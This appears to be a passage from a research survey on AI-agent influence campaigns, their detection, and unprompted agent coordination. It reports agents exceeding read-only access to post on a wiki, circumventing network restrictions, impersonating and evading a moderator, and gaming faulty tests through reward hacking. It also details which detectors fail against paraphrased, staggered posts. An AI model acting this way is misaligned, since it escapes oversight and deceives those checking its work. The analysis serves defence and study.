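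In several of Anthropic's cases, operators kept their agents' instructions in reusable files that listed approved sources, forbidden words and rules for avoiding detection. People using the same files could produce matching propaganda without contacting or knowing one another. The best evidence of coordination in such a campaign is the shared file, which a social media company would not normally see.

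The most autonomous campaigns on public record are also the least documented. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, September 18, 2026) reported that Iran, China and Israeli firms had built agents from Chinese open-weight models, citing unnamed US officials and security researchers. Hundreds of these agents reportedly opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events.

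The officials described this as one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. The sources also called the campaigns crude. The number of accounts is unclear. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* reports thousands of autonomous bots, which could be consistent with hundreds of agents if each ran several accounts.

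One of the Iranian campaigns may be the network whose removal Meta had announced in August, though Meta's description is much more modest. The network had 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities. They ran political meme accounts and tagged real journalists and politicians in the hope of working with them. Meta says some of the content was AI-generated but does not mention autonomous agents.

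About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Iranian network's 31 Instagram accounts, an average of more than 2,500 each. The average for the Mother-Child network's Instagram accounts could have been as low as 240. The Iranian network therefore looks more like a few carefully developed accounts than accounts opened in bulk by hundreds of agents. It could still be the part of a larger campaign that gained an audience, or the two descriptions could be of different operations.

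Meta's report shows that a network run from Iran used fake American identities and some AI-generated material. The Times investigation is credible evidence that agents did more of the work in some campaigns, but does not show how independently they made decisions or whether they adapted to people's replies. The investigation is the closest public evidence so far of the swarms that researchers have warned about. It is consistent with Meta's statement that it had "not yet seen these capabilities deployed extensively at scale", since a few crude campaigns spread over four platforms would hardly count as extensive use.

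### How many people did they reach?

Most of the exposed campaigns had small audiences. Anthropic says most of the content it discovered drew little or no genuine engagement. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful spread for a Chinese operation that tried to exploit local opposition to data centers in the United States.

Better AI personas did not necessarily attract more followers. Meta's best example of a fully synthetic persona, with matching AI-generated photos, videos and biography, comes from the Russian network behind the "International Burke Institute". That network spent about $6,400 on advertising but had only about 200 followers on its Pages and about 200 on Instagram. A network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, spent about $21,400 on advertising and had about 184,200 followers on 24 Pages aimed mainly at African countries. Its operators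 first built an audience with patriotic posts that avoided politics.

Nimmo argued in 2024, as KQED reported, that AI makes content cheaper to produce but doesn't solve the harder problem of distributing it. The later cases mostly support him. Among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed, those that placed material in real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts. Anthropic likewise found that genuine reach was widest where state media distributed the material. One Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare content for a radio station that broadcast it every day, and the operation was rated Category 4 as a result.

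Bogus Bylines shows that AI can help with distribution indirectly. The operators still needed editors to accept their articles to reach a publication's existing audience, but AI improved their English, which made acceptance more likely.

DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but questions whether such campaigns change public opinion. Researchers detected no such change after the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign. The Zurich experiment suggests that tailored, one-to-one arguments may work better than mass posting, but its participants had asked to be persuaded, and no exposed campaign provides comparable evidence from people who had not.

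The evidence that AI-run campaigns reach few people comes from campaigns that someone caught. Anthropic and Meta both try to stop operations before they gain an audience, so many of the cases they publish are small because the companies intervened early. An undiscovered campaign might have more followers, and people might mistake its success for ordinary public opinion.

### Does behavioral detection still work?

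In its August 2026 report, Meta concludes that behavioral detection approaches "remain effective against AI-enabled influence operations". Every network it describes used generative AI, for anything from a profile picture to a complete system of text, images and video. Meta says it identified the networks through behavior, technical evidence and network analysis, which operators find hard to disguise entirely.

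A network run by a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for its websites. Yet one cluster of the accounts promoting them posted identical messages in very short succession, as older campaigns did.

Meta's sample contains only networks it caught, which weakens its argument. Suppose Meta caught 12 AI-using networks through behavioral and technical evidence. It could publish the same report whether 15 such networks were active or 120, though its recall would be 80 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

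Even in this sample, Meta had help at least once. It found the Burke Institute network after OpenAI shared information, and the report cannot show whether Meta would have caught it later without the tip.

Meta could reply that if AI made networks much harder to detect, more of the networks it caught should be ones that did not use AI. Suppose 80 percent of all networks use AI, and using it halves their chance of being caught. AI users would then make up two-thirds of the networks caught, and the chance that all 12 networks Meta describes individually would be AI users is less than 1 percent. This argument is reasonable if many operators still work without AI. But if 98 percent use it, the same calculation gives a 62 percent chance, and the sample is almost no evidence of whether AI makes networks harder to detect.

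The findings of investigators outside the platforms are a better defense of Meta's judgment. Model providers can see operators preparing campaigns, and journalists and researchers follow leads that a platform may not have. If platforms regularly missed large, successful networks, these investigators should find some of them. They have found networks that were still active on social media, such as GTG-54002's 70 fake newsrooms, but most had attracted little attention. Platforms may therefore be missing many campaigns, but few important ones.

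This defense is weaker against the most capable operators. The agent-run campaigns that the Times reported used open-weight models, which Anthropic and OpenAI cannot monitor. The defense is also weaker against campaigns that need few fake accounts. Dark Clark worked through real employees, schools and news outlets, and the successful part of Bogus Bylines worked through real editors. Both reached further than almost all of the fake-account networks, and even a perfect detector of coordinated accounts could have missed them.

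Meta's evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that operators who use AI to write posts, invent faces or automate comments can still leave enough behavioral and technical traces for a platform to find them. We can't infer from it how often they do, and we can infer little about networks run entirely by agents, which Meta had barely encountered. Meta itself expects defenders to lose their present advantage eventually.

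Companies could estimate what they miss by comparing independent searches. If OpenAI found ten networks active on Instagram and Meta had already discovered seven of them, Meta would be catching about 70 percent of networks of that kind. Ten cases would give only a rough estimate, and it would be too high if both companies tended to catch the same careless operators. The estimate would still be more informative than another list of networks that one company had caught.

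## Would the signals survive more capable agents?

Meta's statement that behavioral detection still works is based mostly on campaigns in which people made the main decisions. Agents that plan and adapt for themselves could remove many of the traces those campaigns left, though some are harder to remove than others. Copied text is a by-product of cheap labor, and a language model can rewrite every post without weakening the campaign. Repeating a claim across many accounts, even in different words, is closer to the campaign's purpose, so an operator who wants to hide the repetition may have to spread the claim less.

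Capable models let operators vary their content easily, but checking it is still hard for platforms. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest as asymmetric because attackers can alter content and probe a platform's defenses with little effort, while defenders must verify what they find and lose users' trust when they accuse the wrong people.

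### Wording, timing and links

The *TeleTwin* study, described earlier, also measured how much worse detectors perform when a language model writes the posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a model write campaigns and inserted them among real Telegram messages from June and July 2025, without posting anything on Telegram.

Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Every channel copied a real channel's description and style, and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. It also published either one or four posts a day that pushed a fictional claim, such as a rumor about a new humanitarian corridor. The researchers created 20 kinds of campaign, generated each three times, and scored five detectors by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

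| What the detector compares | AUC when the trace is strong | AUC when the trace is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 for copied posts | 0.36–0.53 for paraphrases |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 for nearly simultaneous posts | 0.42–0.54 for posts spread over hours |
| Links | 1.00 with a shared link | No useful signal without one |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for paraphrases with distinctive names | 0.63–0.81 for small campaigns, wartime or vague claims |
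| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 for vague claims at one post a day |

The detectors for identical text, posting times and links each depend on a single habit, and each failed when the campaign dropped that habit. A detector that compares the meaning of posts worked better. It turns each post into a list of numbers so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if one is in English and the other in Russian. It found every campaign that posted its claim four times a day, including those that mixed the two languages.

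Slower campaigns were much harder to find than you would expect from their AUC, because investigators start with the channels ranked most suspicious. When ten channels each paraphrased a vague claim once a day, the detector's top ten included one channel from the campaign on average. When each channel used its own borrowed voice, the average was about 0.3. Picking ten channels at random would have found about 0.5 on average.

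This concealment reduces the number of messages each channel delivers. If a channel posts its claim once a day instead of four times, the operator would need four times as many channels, each with a believable cover and its own audience, to deliver the same number of messages.

An operator loses nothing by rewording posts, but staggering them or dropping links can make a campaign less effective. Antonakaki and Ioannidis go too far in concluding that all three changes have no drawback for the operator. A campaign to make a hashtag trend or to shape the reaction to a debate needs many posts in a short time. A campaign built around imitation news sites needs links to bring readers to them. Most of Doppelganger's later advertisements on Meta's services had no links, so operators can do without them, but such advertisements are a poor way to send people to a website.

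### Persona history and connections

Even a model that can write a year's worth of plausible posts in minutes cannot make a new account a year old, so an operator has to register accounts early and wait, or buy old ones. A bought account may change its habits abruptly, which is the kind of shift that Ariyarathne and colleagues' method is meant to detect. An agent could avoid this by imitating the previous owner, but its posts about the owner's old interests would not serve the campaign.

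*BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment on disguised profiles, combined records of 1,907 real Reddit accounts with 1,000 simulated bots run by GPT-4o mini. The bots spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics, and discussed other news as cover. Their profiles and activity levels followed statistics from real users.

The researchers trained and tested 11 older bot detectors on these accounts. One that read only the text was right 50.8 percent of the time. Four that used profile and activity data scored between 71 and 78 percent, compared with 80 to 97 percent on four older datasets that people had labeled by hand. Even these scores are weaker than they look, because about 66 percent of the accounts were real. A program that called every account human would have beaten the text detector and come within 12 points of the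 best profile detector.

Detectors that used the network of replies did better, with a top score of 89.9 percent, but partly because of a flaw in the simulation. The bots could reply to real users, but those users' activity had been recorded before the bots existed, so it included no replies to them. A detector could therefore spot the bots by their one-way conversations. When Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the links at random to imitate human replies, the two best methods initially did worse.

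*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer detector with 97.5 percent accuracy on the same bots. The detector reached 99 percent with profile data alone, but only 55 percent with the sequence of posts, reposts and replies alone. Because it was trained on other accounts from the same simulation, it may have learned how this simulation fills in a profile. It may not work as well on another operator's bots, which could look quite different.

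The fox8 network consisted of real bots driven by ChatGPT. When Yang and Menczer tested them with Botometer, an older detector that uses more than 1,000 account features, it rated them as human-like. Ariyarathne and colleagues instead compared what the accounts reposted, and separated them from genuine users with an F1 of 0.99. That test was probably too easy, because the genuine accounts came from datasets assembled several years earlier. The same method averaged an F1 of 0.53 on 32 state-linked campaigns.

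Connections to real people are harder to produce than a profile because the other person has to accept them, but a capable agent may still get them. Simple bots on Facebook had high acceptance rates long before language models could hold a conversation, and a persona that gives good answers should do at least as well. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) warns that network-based detectors become less adequate as simulated agents learn to build human-like networks, although its own approach works poorly beyond about 2,000 agents because a model cannot process the whole network at once.

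When a campaign persuades real people, the remaining evidence also becomes harder to interpret. In another part of their study, Antonakaki and Ioannidis let simulated ordinary channels follow a campaign's channels for a week. The ordinary channels rarely forwarded the campaign's posts, but in each run they published between 24 and 50 posts of their own that restated its claims. They published no such posts in runs where no ordinary channel followed the campaign. The meaning detector then flagged some of the persuaded channels, so a platform that acted on its results would have punished part of the campaign's audience.

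### Infrastructure

Each extra account needs some of the following: a device, an internet address, a phone number or a way to pay. Better writing doesn't give an operator more of these, and an operator who shares them between accounts to get by with fewer creates a link that a platform can find. For example, the network of 70 fake newsrooms published in about 20 languages but ran all its sites from one deployment.

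Agents could manage such resources more carefully than tired staff do, and avoid mistakes such as renaming a whole set of Pages at once. Keeping accounts separate would still cost money, and more for larger networks, so the expense protects platforms better against thousands of accounts than against a few dozen well-funded ones. The simulations in this section cover only what accounts post and whom they interact with, so there is no experimental evidence on infrastructure signals comparable to the results on wording. The case for these signals comes from real investigations, mostly of operations that people ran.

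### What agents do when they know their teammates

An operator could make the accounts look unrelated by giving each agent the goal and leaving the rest to its own judgment. Orlando and colleagues tested how much coordination this produces. Their simulation had ten operators promoting a candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary users, whose profiles came from real Twitter accounts. Half of the ordinary users sympathized with the campaign and half opposed it. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran three for each of three settings:

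- **Shared goal.** The operators knew what to promote but not who else was promoting it.
- **Known teammates.** Each operator also had the names of the other nine.
- **Group planning.** Every five rounds, the operators also reviewed their results and proposed tactics. A separate agent combined the proposals into five recommendations for everyone.

In the table, density is the share of possible links between operators that formed through comments or re-shares. Co-sharing measures how much pairs of agents re-shared the same posts.

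| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Group planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density among operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | Not reported |
| Text similarity | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Co-sharing | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The shared goal alone had a large effect. Operators re-shared other operators 82 percent of the time, even though they had no list of names. Choosing accounts at random would have produced a rate of 18 percent, since operators made up 9 of the 49 other agents. The hashtag probably helped them find one another, because only operators knew it at the start.

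A list of names raised density almost as much as group planning did. Each agent knew from the list whose posts to support, and the public feed provided much of the information they would have got from a planning session. One agent explained that it had repeated a message because earlier versions had attracted engagement. Another re-shared a post because several teammates had already engaged with it. Agents could copy what worked without discussing it, and the planning sessions mostly produced similar recommendations, such as boosting successful posts and promoting one another. Density also had little room to rise, since about 80 of the 90 possible links already existed.

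Planning mattered more for co-sharing, where knowing the names produced less than half of the total increase. The main text says that agents in the known-teammates setting received no coordination guidelines, but the appendix describes the prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, part of the increase came from those instructions rather than from knowing the names.

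An investigator could easily have found these operators, but nobody had told them to hide. They were assigned to make a hashtag visible, and openly supporting one another was a sensible way to do it. Agents told to avoid detection would have a reason to ignore their teammates' posts, but the experiment does not show how well they would manage. Agents given a list of their teammates might leave almost no direct links, while those without one might do poorly because they cannot deliberately avoid accounts they do not recognize.

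Hidden agents would still need to exchange information to adjust their plans together. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proves that when agents conceal messages in their ordinary behavior below a certain rate of information, an observer who sees only that behavior cannot do better than guess. A low rate also limits how much the agents can tell one another, but a group given its goal at the start may not need to say much.

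### Can many weak signals reveal a common goal?

Agents can vary their wording, schedules and connections, but a campaign's accounts must favor its goal at least slightly to advance it. A defender can try to detect this bias by averaging over many accounts.

Suppose each account receives a score for how strongly its posts favor a candidate. Among genuine users the average score is zero and the standard deviation, the typical spread, is one. Each campaign account leans toward the candidate by 0.1 standard deviations, which is far too little to notice in a single account. If the scores of *m* accounts vary independently, the random variation in their average shrinks to 1/√*m*, while the lean stays at 0.1. The average therefore stands out by

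0.1 / (1/√*m*) = 0.1 × √*m*

For 50 accounts the result is 0.7, which a group of 50 genuine accounts would reach by chance about a quarter of the time. For 1,000 accounts it is 3.2, which would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

The operator can respond by making each account lean less. To keep the result below 2, the operator must keep each account's lean below 2/√*m*, which limits the combined lean to less than 2√*m*, or about 14 for 50 accounts and 63 for 1,000. If influence is proportional to the lean, twenty times as many accounts give the operator only about 4.5 times as much influence. Detection can therefore limit influence even when it is not certain. Schroeder and colleagues argue that technical defenses should aim to make swarms more complex and expensive to run, since foolproof prevention is out of reach.

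The argument works only if the defender already knows which accounts to average. If the 1,000 campaign accounts are mixed with 9,000 genuine ones, the average lean falls to 0.01 and the result drops from 3.2 to 1. Picking out the accounts that favor the candidate most does not help, because the 1,000 most favorable of 100,000 genuine accounts would average about 2.7 without any campaign.

The defender therefore has to choose the group using evidence unrelated to the accounts' opinions, such as registration dates or shared hosting. Trying many groups creates false alarms, because about eight in every 10,000 groups of 1,000 genuine accounts would reach 3.2 by chance. If the defender already has strong technical evidence that the accounts belong together, averaging adds little evidence of a common controller, though it can help show what the accounts are for.

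Genuine users' opinions are also not independent, because users read the same news and influence one another. A correlation of only 0.01 between any two users' scores raises the random variation in the average of 1,000 accounts from 0.032 to about 0.105, so a lean of 0.1 no longer stands out. A real community can also lean much further than 0.1 for its own reasons. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements.

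### Looking for the effect instead of the accounts

A defender who cannot identify the group could watch the whole population for unusual changes of opinion. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that such system-level detection will become necessary because individual posts can look normal even when their combined effect does not.

One study used language models to simulate discussions among 200 people, with opinions taken from Reddit users' histories, and added 80 agents that argued against the majority view for 50 rounds. Compared with runs without the agents, the share of simulated people who took the agents' side rose by 33.2 percentage points on capitalism, 21.5 on Brexit, 12.5 on abortion and 0.5 on feminism. In further tests on abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did. When 80 agents left after 30 rounds,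 their side's share was still 5.5 points higher at the end. A platform that noticed the change late might find that the accounts responsible had stopped posting.

He and colleagues could measure these shifts because they had run the same discussions without the agents. A platform has no such comparison, and a scandal or a good speech can also move opinion by 12 points. Their explanation of the differences between topics, that strong consensus protects a population, is unconvincing. The majority on capitalism was the largest in the runs without agents, at 89.4 percent, and it shrank the most.

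They found that in a population of 50, a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised its side's share from 10.4 to 42.9 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 20 agents had no effect on 200 people, unless visibility matters much more than the number of agents. If it does, an operator might do better with one prominent persona than with a swarm, and methods that look for coordination between accounts would have nothing to detect.

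### How far do the simulations carry over?

*TeleTwin* provides the most direct check because it compares a simulated Telegram with the real one. Antonakaki and Ioannidis turned 100 channels into agents, each based on a real channel's posts and habits from March to May 2025. Real messages from 20 state-affiliated channels supplied the news. Every simulated hour, active agents read up to 12 recent messages and chose what to write and forward. The researchers then compared the results with what the real channels published from June to August, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel.

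Nobody told the agents that a war had begun, yet their daily number of posts about the region's conflicts followed the real pattern fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.86. A simple statistical model that posted more when official sources did reached 0.64. But the agents reacted far too weakly on the first day of the war, when posts about the conflict rose to 2.2 times their previous level in the simulation and 10.6 times in reality. Over the whole period, the agents also wrote about the conflict twice as often as the real channels, and a program could tell their posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

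Detectors performed much worse inside this simulation. The one that compares meaning had perfectly distinguished the paraphrase campaign from real messages, but its AUC was only about 0.6 when the ordinary messages were simulated. To catch 80 percent of the campaign's channels, it had to flag more than half of the 120 ordinary channels. Some of the loss came from the campaign's channels publishing more cover posts than in the earlier test, but the main reason was that one model wrote the ordinary channels, which made them unnaturally similar.

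The error can also go the other way. *BotSim*'s missing replies made network-based detectors look better than they would on a real platform. Orlando and colleagues gave all ten operators the same model and nearly the same instructions, which probably made their posts more alike than those in a real campaign with more variety. He and colleagues measured how language models respond to persuasion, and people may respond differently. A simulation can therefore show that something is possible, but its percentages are poor estimates of how often it would happen on Instagram or Telegram.

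The tests that inserted campaigns into real Telegram messages are more informative, because at least the channels outside the campaigns were real. Their results for identical text, timing and links should carry over well to more capable agents, since any competent model can reword a post. Comparing meaning worked in these tests, but it is less certain to keep working. The inserted campaigns repeated fixed claims, had only two weeks of history and did not react to being caught. The model that wrote them, like those behind *BotSim* and Orlando and colleagues' agents, dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A more capable agent might support a goal with a different argument each time, which would leave fewer posts with similar meanings to detect.

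## Can agents coordinate without being told to, and would anyone notice?

The investigations described so far looked for an operator, such as a company, a state agency or one man in Bangladesh. If agents begin to coordinate on their own, there may be no operator to find. They may work for unrelated people, so no payment or login connects their owners, and a shared data center is weak evidence of a link. The agents also don't need false identities, because an agent can truthfully state which model it runs on and whom it works for while adjusting its behavior to suit other agents.

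The investigator then has only the similar behavior to examine, and it can have at least four causes. For example, 40 shopping agents might all recommend the same kettle on the same morning.

| Cause | How it could happen | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| A common instruction | The owners all installed a template that favors the brand | All 40 agents change when someone edits the template |
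| Messages between agents | The agents settle on the kettle through a channel they can all read | The agreement breaks down when the channel closes |
| Imitation | A few agents recommend the kettle, and the rest read their reviews | The recommendation spreads from the first few to agents that could see them |
| The same underlying model | Copies of one model compare the same kettles and reach the same answer | New copies with no contact choose the same kettle |

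A shopper would be wrong to count 40 independent opinions in any of the four cases. The agents have an agreement only when they exchange messages, and a person might have planned the result only in the template case. Several causes can also operate at once. To separate them, an investigator usually has to change something about the agents or their surroundings, which an outsider can rarely do.

### Thousands of agents on a dormant wiki

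In the spring of 2026, agents built by OpenAI turned an almost abandoned German-language wiki for programmers into a message board. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, made the case public on September 4 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The group found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were trying to do well on a test, not to influence anyone's opinions, and as far as the researchers could tell, nobody had told them to work together.

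Each agent had to answer a series of timed questions, usually five, by looking things up on the web. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of more than 43 minutes, and then only 65 seconds for the next question. An agent that got the answer from another agent could save most of that time. The agents had permission only to read the internet, but they discovered that some old wikis accepted changes through that access.

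Activity grew over about six weeks:

- **May 11:** Agents first tried to edit a public wiki.
- **May 24:** They succeeded on the German wiki, DSE, and began posting lists of useful links.
- **June 2:** A volunteer moderator noticed what looked like spam and started deleting it by hand.
- **June 16:** Activity jumped, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. Agents now addressed one another directly, asked for answers and pooled their results.
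- **June 19:** An agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and created a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.
- **June 20:** An agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions. Fourteen minutes later, another reported that it had worked.
- **June 21:** Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on the wiki.
- **June 22:** The agents abruptly stopped, apart from a few edits on July 1 and 2.

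Some agents impersonated the site's moderators. Yet *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OAIResearchMar26. The agents were thus open about their origin, even when they deceived the person trying to stop them.

It is unclear how so many agents found the same obscure site. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that training may have taught them. If agents that used the wiki scored better, training could have reinforced the choice, and later copies would have started out knowing where to look. Alternatively, copies of one model facing the same obstacle may have independently arrived at the same solution. The way the researchers found the wiki gives this second explanation some support. They asked a language model what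 kinds of website an agent with read-only access could write to, and one of its suggestions was the type of wiki software involved. Under either explanation, the agents could have gathered on the same site before exchanging any messages.

The moderator noticed the activity after nine days but took it for spam. The first visits linked to OpenAI came after four weeks, and the public learned about it after more than three months. This case was relatively easy to detect, because the agents wrote in plain language on a public site that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The same posts would have been much harder to notice on a busy forum. Once people knew what to look for, they found other sites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported at least a dozen within days, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek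 on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more.

### OpenAI's reply

Reuters first reported the researchers' findings, along with claims by unnamed sources that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. An OpenAI spokesperson said the activity was unrelated to a separate recent incident in which the company's agents attacked the software-sharing site Hugging Face, and so did not belong in the report on that incident. The company also denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

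On September 5, OpenAI confirmed in a statement that "our agents wrote to several internet sites" and described this as misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what people intended. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement in full. OpenAI said it had considered the incident similar to others it had already disclosed, and admitted that it needed to expand its disclosure practices. It did not say when it had learned of the activity. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived.

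On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on concerning behavior from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary. Outsiders discovered the wiki because its edit history was public, and they would have been much less likely to find a similar message board on a private server.

### A significant result from a faulty test

By quoting the agents' messages, the Nightingale researchers showed that the agents had coordinated. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tried to measure the coordination statistically from the same public data. The data contain 14,591 edits under 3,103 names, but the number of agents is uncertain because one agent could have used several names.

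An error in Murtuza's first analysis produced what looked like strong confirmation of coordination between agents, with a p-value of about 0.0005. Murtuza found four kinds of mistake in the analysis.

**The test could not show whether the agents had coordinated.** The analysis collected pairs of edits that agents made to the same page within 24 hours and counted how many pairs came from different agents. It then shuffled the agents' names 2,000 times to see what count chance would produce, a version of the permutation test described earlier. But the program had already discarded every pair in which both edits came from the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore came from different agents, and shuffling the names could only lower that number. The p-value was 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can give. Any set of edits of this size would have given the same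 result, whatever the agents had done.

**The program gave each edit only one label.** It checked a list of behaviors in order and stopped at the first match. The broadest behavior, labeled "coordination", applied whenever a different agent had made the previous edit to the page within 24 hours. So many edits received this label that four rarer behaviors, including returning to a page after its deletion, had a count of zero. A separate search for messages between agents found only 33 edits because it looked for words such as "send" and "reply", while the agents mostly used words such as "relay", "cohort" and "timer".

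**Records disappeared when the program joined the files.** One file listed page names with a prefix and another without it, so the program matched none of the 5,217 deletions to a page's edits. It also dropped some valid dates without warning. It removed rarely seen agents too early, which excluded many that appeared only once, to restore a page.

**A few busy pages dominated the totals.** Almost every visiting agent edited the welcome page or one of a few other general pages, and eight such pages raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Murtuza first removed these pages from the whole analysis. This was a mistake because it discarded the record of the moderator restoring the welcome page at least nine times after agents defaced it. The final version excludes the pages only where their size would distort a result.

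| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of edits by different agents | 2,286,667 of 2,286,667 | 24,052 of 27,162 (88.55%) |
| p-value | About 0.0005, apparently for coordination | About 0.001, in the opposite direction |
| Edits identified as communication | 33 | 4,320 |
| Deletions matched to a page's edits | 0 of 5,217 | 3,969 of 5,217 |
| Restored pages linked to the deletion they followed | 0 | 62 |

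In the corrected test, edits close together came from the same agent more often than chance would predict. Agents often made several edits in a row to a page they were already building. The result held at all four minimum activity levels that Murtuza tried.

This does not mean that the agents worked alone. If the 606 agents in the test had each made the same number of edits, shuffling their names would have produced pairs from different agents about 99.8 percent of the time, which left almost no room for coordination to push the figure higher. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power, but the problem is more basic, because a relay page shared by ten cooperating agents could easily score below chance too.

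The evidence that remained after correction is more direct. Of the edits analyzed, 4,320 (31.6 percent) were identified as communication. All 132 that Murtuza sampled contained at least one of the more telling terms, which suggests few false matches but does not show how many messages the search missed. The data also show that agents using 53 different names restored 62 pages that the same moderator had deleted. Many agents therefore persisted, though each could have restored a page it needed without consulting the others.

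Murtuza also found that pages received about 0.6 fewer edits on average in the week after a deletion than in the week before (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). Chance does not explain the drop, but deletion may not have caused all of it. Pages may also have stopped being useful when the timed questions ended, and nearly all activity stopped on June 22. Comparing these pages with similar ones that the moderator had not deleted would help separate these explanations.

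In this case, people learned far more from reading the messages than they could have from the timing statistics. If the agents had written in code or used a private server, an investigator might have had only the statistics.

### What counts as coordination on Moltbook?

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, similar behavior is much harder to interpret. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) covers public activity there from January 28 to February 26, 2026, including 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments.

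Mukherjee and colleagues define a coordination episode as at least *k* different agents taking the same kind of action, such as commenting or voting, on the same post or comment within a set number of minutes. The episode must also begin soon after the target appears. Overlapping windows count as a single episode. A computer can apply this definition to the whole site, but they point out that the labels are weak, because nobody checked whether the agents in an episode had a common goal or knew about one another.

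About 98 percent of the episodes lasted less than a day, partly because the definition covers only bursts of activity early in a post's life. Posts with an episode received about six times as much early interaction as similar posts without one, and appeared about 3.4 times as often in the researchers' periodic snapshots of Moltbook's feeds.

Mukherjee and colleagues treat these differences as associations and don't claim that coordination caused them. Even as associations they are hard to interpret, because a post counts as coordinated only if several agents respond to it quickly. An interesting post would meet that condition, receive more interaction and stay in the feed longer without any coordination.

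Any of the four causes could lead several agents to support the same post on Moltbook. An owner may tell them to, they may arrange it in a comment thread, or they may imitate other agents. If they run on the same model, they may also each find the post interesting when it reaches the top of the feed. Researchers cannot tell these causes apart using records of comments and votes, because the records do not show the agents' instructions or what the agents would have done alone.

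### How cheating spreads between agents

A researcher who controls the agents can change one cause at a time, as Vaid (2026) did in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which had to solve programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, against the instructions.

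In most experiments, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Changes to the record, the instructions, the chat or the model had very different effects:

| Cause | What changed | How many agents cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Common instruction | A sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 4 of 68 without it, 30 of 68 with it |
| Imitation | One accepted cheat in the record | 44% without it, 96% with it |
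| Messages | A chat message to the team | 54 of 84 with no message, 53 of 84 when the cheater endorsed the cheat, 18 of 84 when an honest agent warned against it |
| Underlying model | Claude Opus 5.5 in place of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with an accepted cheat in view | Nearly all the GPT-5.6 Luna agents, none of 84 Claude agents |

The sentence about acceptance was enough to start some of the cheating, and it spread when agents saw a teammate succeed by cheating, so no agent had to persuade another. Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

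Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, with no labels showing whether it had passed. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

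The comparison between 44 and 2 percent is convincing because the smaller experiments changed only what an agent saw and found the same effect. By itself it would be weak evidence, since neighbors may behave alike for other reasons. When the honest agents posted warnings, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30.

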